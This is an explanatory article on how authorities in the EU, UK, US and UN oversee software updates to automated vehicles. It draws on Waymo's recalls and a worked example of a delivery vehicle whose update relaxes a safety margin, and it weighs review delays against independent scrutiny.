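The task gets harder when one neural network does all the driving. In October 2026, Japan asked the UN group on automated driving to consider whether such "end-to-end" systems need their own rules. GlobalAutoRegs, a site that catalogues UN vehicle documents, records the discussions on its *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) page and others. It lists concerns from Japan's paper that engineers can see little of how such a system makes decisions and that those decisions are hard to reproduce. Retraining the network to handle roundabouts could also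 change how it brakes for cyclists, so a manufacturer could rarely rule out an effect on the approval.

### Who must watch for unplanned change

UN Regulation 155 (R155) requires manufacturers to monitor their vehicles for cyber-attacks and newly discovered weaknesses, respond within a reasonable time, and report to the approval authority at least once a year. These duties continue after the vehicles are sold.

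Article 72 of the AI Act has a wider scope. Providers of high-risk systems must follow a written plan to collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life, and use it to check that the system still complies. The article will have little practical effect until the high-risk duties start, on 2 December 2027 for the listed sensitive uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as lifts.

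The AI Act's high-risk duties do not apply directly to road vehicles, which remain under vehicle law. The European Union's type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles require manufacturers to show that the driving system is free of unreasonable risk during its lifetime and to run a safety management system.

UN Regulation 185, which a UN forum adopted on 24 June 2026, will add international rules for automated driving. The formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object, and the regulation takes effect after that unless more than a fifth of them do. This timing fits the January 2027 date in The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). UN News (2026) gave too early a date when it reported that the regulation would enter into force in about a month.

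Under the draft rules summarised in Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a manufacturer must show through a safety case that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. It must then monitor the system in service and report significant safety events. The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group says the rules rely more on these duties than on tests with fixed pass marks. This approach suits a system that changes, but it makes the quality of the monitoring much more important.

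The rules do not specify which measurements are good enough. The European Commission tested possible indicators on recordings that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. For distance to the vehicle ahead, it reported an area under the curve of 0.883, which means the indicator ranks a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time. But the recordings are of human drivers, and robotaxis may have different kinds of accident.

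The UK has also suggested possible requirements for how an automated vehicle behaves when expected remote support does not arrive. These requirements would address the problem Waymo's cars had in the San Francisco blackout.

In Great Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act requires ministers to assess how authorised vehicles perform on the roads and to publish reports. Companies have their own continuing duties, but ministers will be able to compare vehicles from different companies, which no single manufacturer can do.

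The United States had no federal safety rule for automated driving in force in May 2026. The country belongs to a separate UN agreement that lets countries decide whether to adopt a common set of technical rules. NHTSA asked for public comment on the draft of those rules in its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026). The agency is also updating its voluntary guidance, possibly with a chapter on safety monitoring after deployment, and will take comments until July 2027.

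### Who can order a halt or a repair

Under US law, a manufacturer that finds a safety defect in its vehicles must report it to NHTSA and repair it free of charge. NHTSA can order a recall if the manufacturer refuses, but it must first give the company a chance to contest the decision. In practice, most recalls are voluntary.

A manufacturer can file a software recall after it has repaired every affected car. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) concerns collisions between Waymo cars and gates, chains and similar barriers. NHTSA opened an investigation in May 2024, citing seven collisions, and Waymo later reported nine more. No one was injured. Waymo released improved software on 7 November 2024, and all 1,212 affected cars had it by 26 December. Waymo filed the recall 137 days later, on 12 May 2025, to meet its reporting obligations.

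Waymo had no owners to notify because it owned all the cars. The cars needed no further work, but the recall created a public record of the defect and made Waymo legally responsible for the adequacy of the repair. Waymo's school-bus recall followed the same pattern, and Waymo reported it to NHTSA 23 days after the last installation.

NHTSA does not test a repair before the manufacturer installs it, so the real test takes place on public roads. In the report on the gate collisions, Waymo described the difference between the old and new software in one sentence: "The remedy includes a new software update." It said the update had "significantly reduced the likelihood" of such collisions but gave no collision rate for either version. If incidents continue, NHTSA can open a recall query, as it did over the school buses, and can order further action if the repair proves inadequate.

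States can act faster. After Waymo's driverless cars entered work zones in November 2026, California took six days to ban them from freeways. It did not have to prove a defect in the software or design a repair.

European authorities can intervene before and after sale. *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018) covers type approval and market surveillance, which includes checks on vehicles already on sale or in use. National authorities can order a manufacturer to correct or recall vehicles, and the European Commission can test vehicles itself. Under the UK Act, ministers will be able to restrict, suspend or withdraw a vehicle's authorisation. The AI Act gives national authorities similar powers over high-risk systems, including ordering a recall.

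### One update under three sets of rules

Suppose the delivery vehicle slows from 8 to 5 m/s whenever someone is standing at the kerb. Drivers behind it complain, so its maker releases an update that slows it only to 7 m/s. The numbers are invented, and braking and reaction time are the same as before.

If a person steps out 6 m ahead, the vehicle stops with 1.4 m to spare under the old software but hits the person at about 4.2 m/s (15 km/h) under the new software. Yet none of the figures behind the approval has changed. The vehicle still detects obstacles at 15 m, brakes at 4 m/s² and stays below its limit of 8 m/s. Its stopping margin at 7 m/s is 6.8 m, more than the 4.6 m in the approval tests.

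The comparison assumes the vehicle is large enough to count as an ordinary road vehicle. Small delivery robots may need their own category, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Regulatory fitness for Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

| Stage | EU type approval | UK Act, once fully in force | US federal law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before installation | maker decides whether the update affects the approval and, if so, applies to the authority | company must ensure that the vehicle still qualifies as safely self-driving | no approval needed |
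| In service | maker monitors the vehicle under its safety management system | company and government both monitor it | company monitors it; NHTSA investigates reported incidents |
| After injuries | authorities can order a correction or recall | ministers can restrict or suspend the authorisation | maker recalls the software, or NHTSA orders it to |

In the EU, whether the update affects the approval may depend on how detailed the approval documents are. If they describe slowing to 5 m/s near pedestrians, it plainly does. If they give only the top speed and the braking tests, the maker could record that the update has no effect and install it the same week.

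The British standard is broader. The Act aims for vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, who slow down when somebody may step into the road. A company could fail this standard even if every measured figure is within its limit. But unless the detailed rules require advance approval of such updates, the government may discover the problem only from incidents.

In the United States, the maker could install the update overnight, because federal vehicle standards cover equipment such as brakes and lights but not how much room software leaves around a person at the kerb. NHTSA would have to show that the new behaviour was a safety defect, and the maker could reply that human drivers often pass pedestrians at 7 m/s.

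### Delay and scrutiny

The main objection to prior approval is that it leaves known dangers on the road while officials review the fix. If Waymo's cars had kept receiving citations at the same rate as during the faulty school-bus release, a 60-day review of the fix could have meant about 15 more. In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed that regulators check how a company manages its AI instead of reapproving each new version of a model.

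Waymo's record also supports the opposite criticism, that companies certifying their own updates escape scrutiny until something goes wrong. The update that introduced the school-bus defect needed no federal approval, and incidents continued after a correction that Waymo had validated itself.

A rough calculation shows that reviewing updates before release reduces incidents only if reviewers catch enough bad updates to offset the delay to useful ones. Suppose a company releases 20 useful updates a year, each of which prevents one dangerous incident a week, and one bad update, which causes ten incidents a week for eight weeks. Delaying every update by two weeks for review allows 40 incidents that the useful updates would have prevented. If reviewers catch half of the bad updates, they prevent an average of 40 incidents a year, so the review has no net benefit. It does net harm if corrections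 to the bad updates they miss must also wait two weeks. If reviewers catch three-quarters of the bad updates, they prevent an average of 60 incidents a year, and the review is worthwhile.

Reviewers who only repeat the company's own tests are unlikely to catch many bad updates, because those updates have usually passed the same tests already. They would do better to choose their own test scenarios, such as a school bus that stays stopped for a minute.

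The objection that review causes delay is strong for repairs but weak for updates like the delivery vehicle's. Holding that update back for two weeks slows drivers down a little but makes nobody less safe. There is therefore good reason to require outside review before a company relaxes a safeguard or enters a new kind of road, but to let it install urgent repairs first and justify them afterwards. Companies would then have an incentive to label every update a repair, and a real repair can include other changes, as the school-bus correction did. The regulator would therefore need to see every change in each update labelled a repair.

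If regulators always let a company immediately restrict the roads its vehicles use or the hours they run, as Waymo did after the April flood incident, people need not be at risk while the permanent repair is under review.
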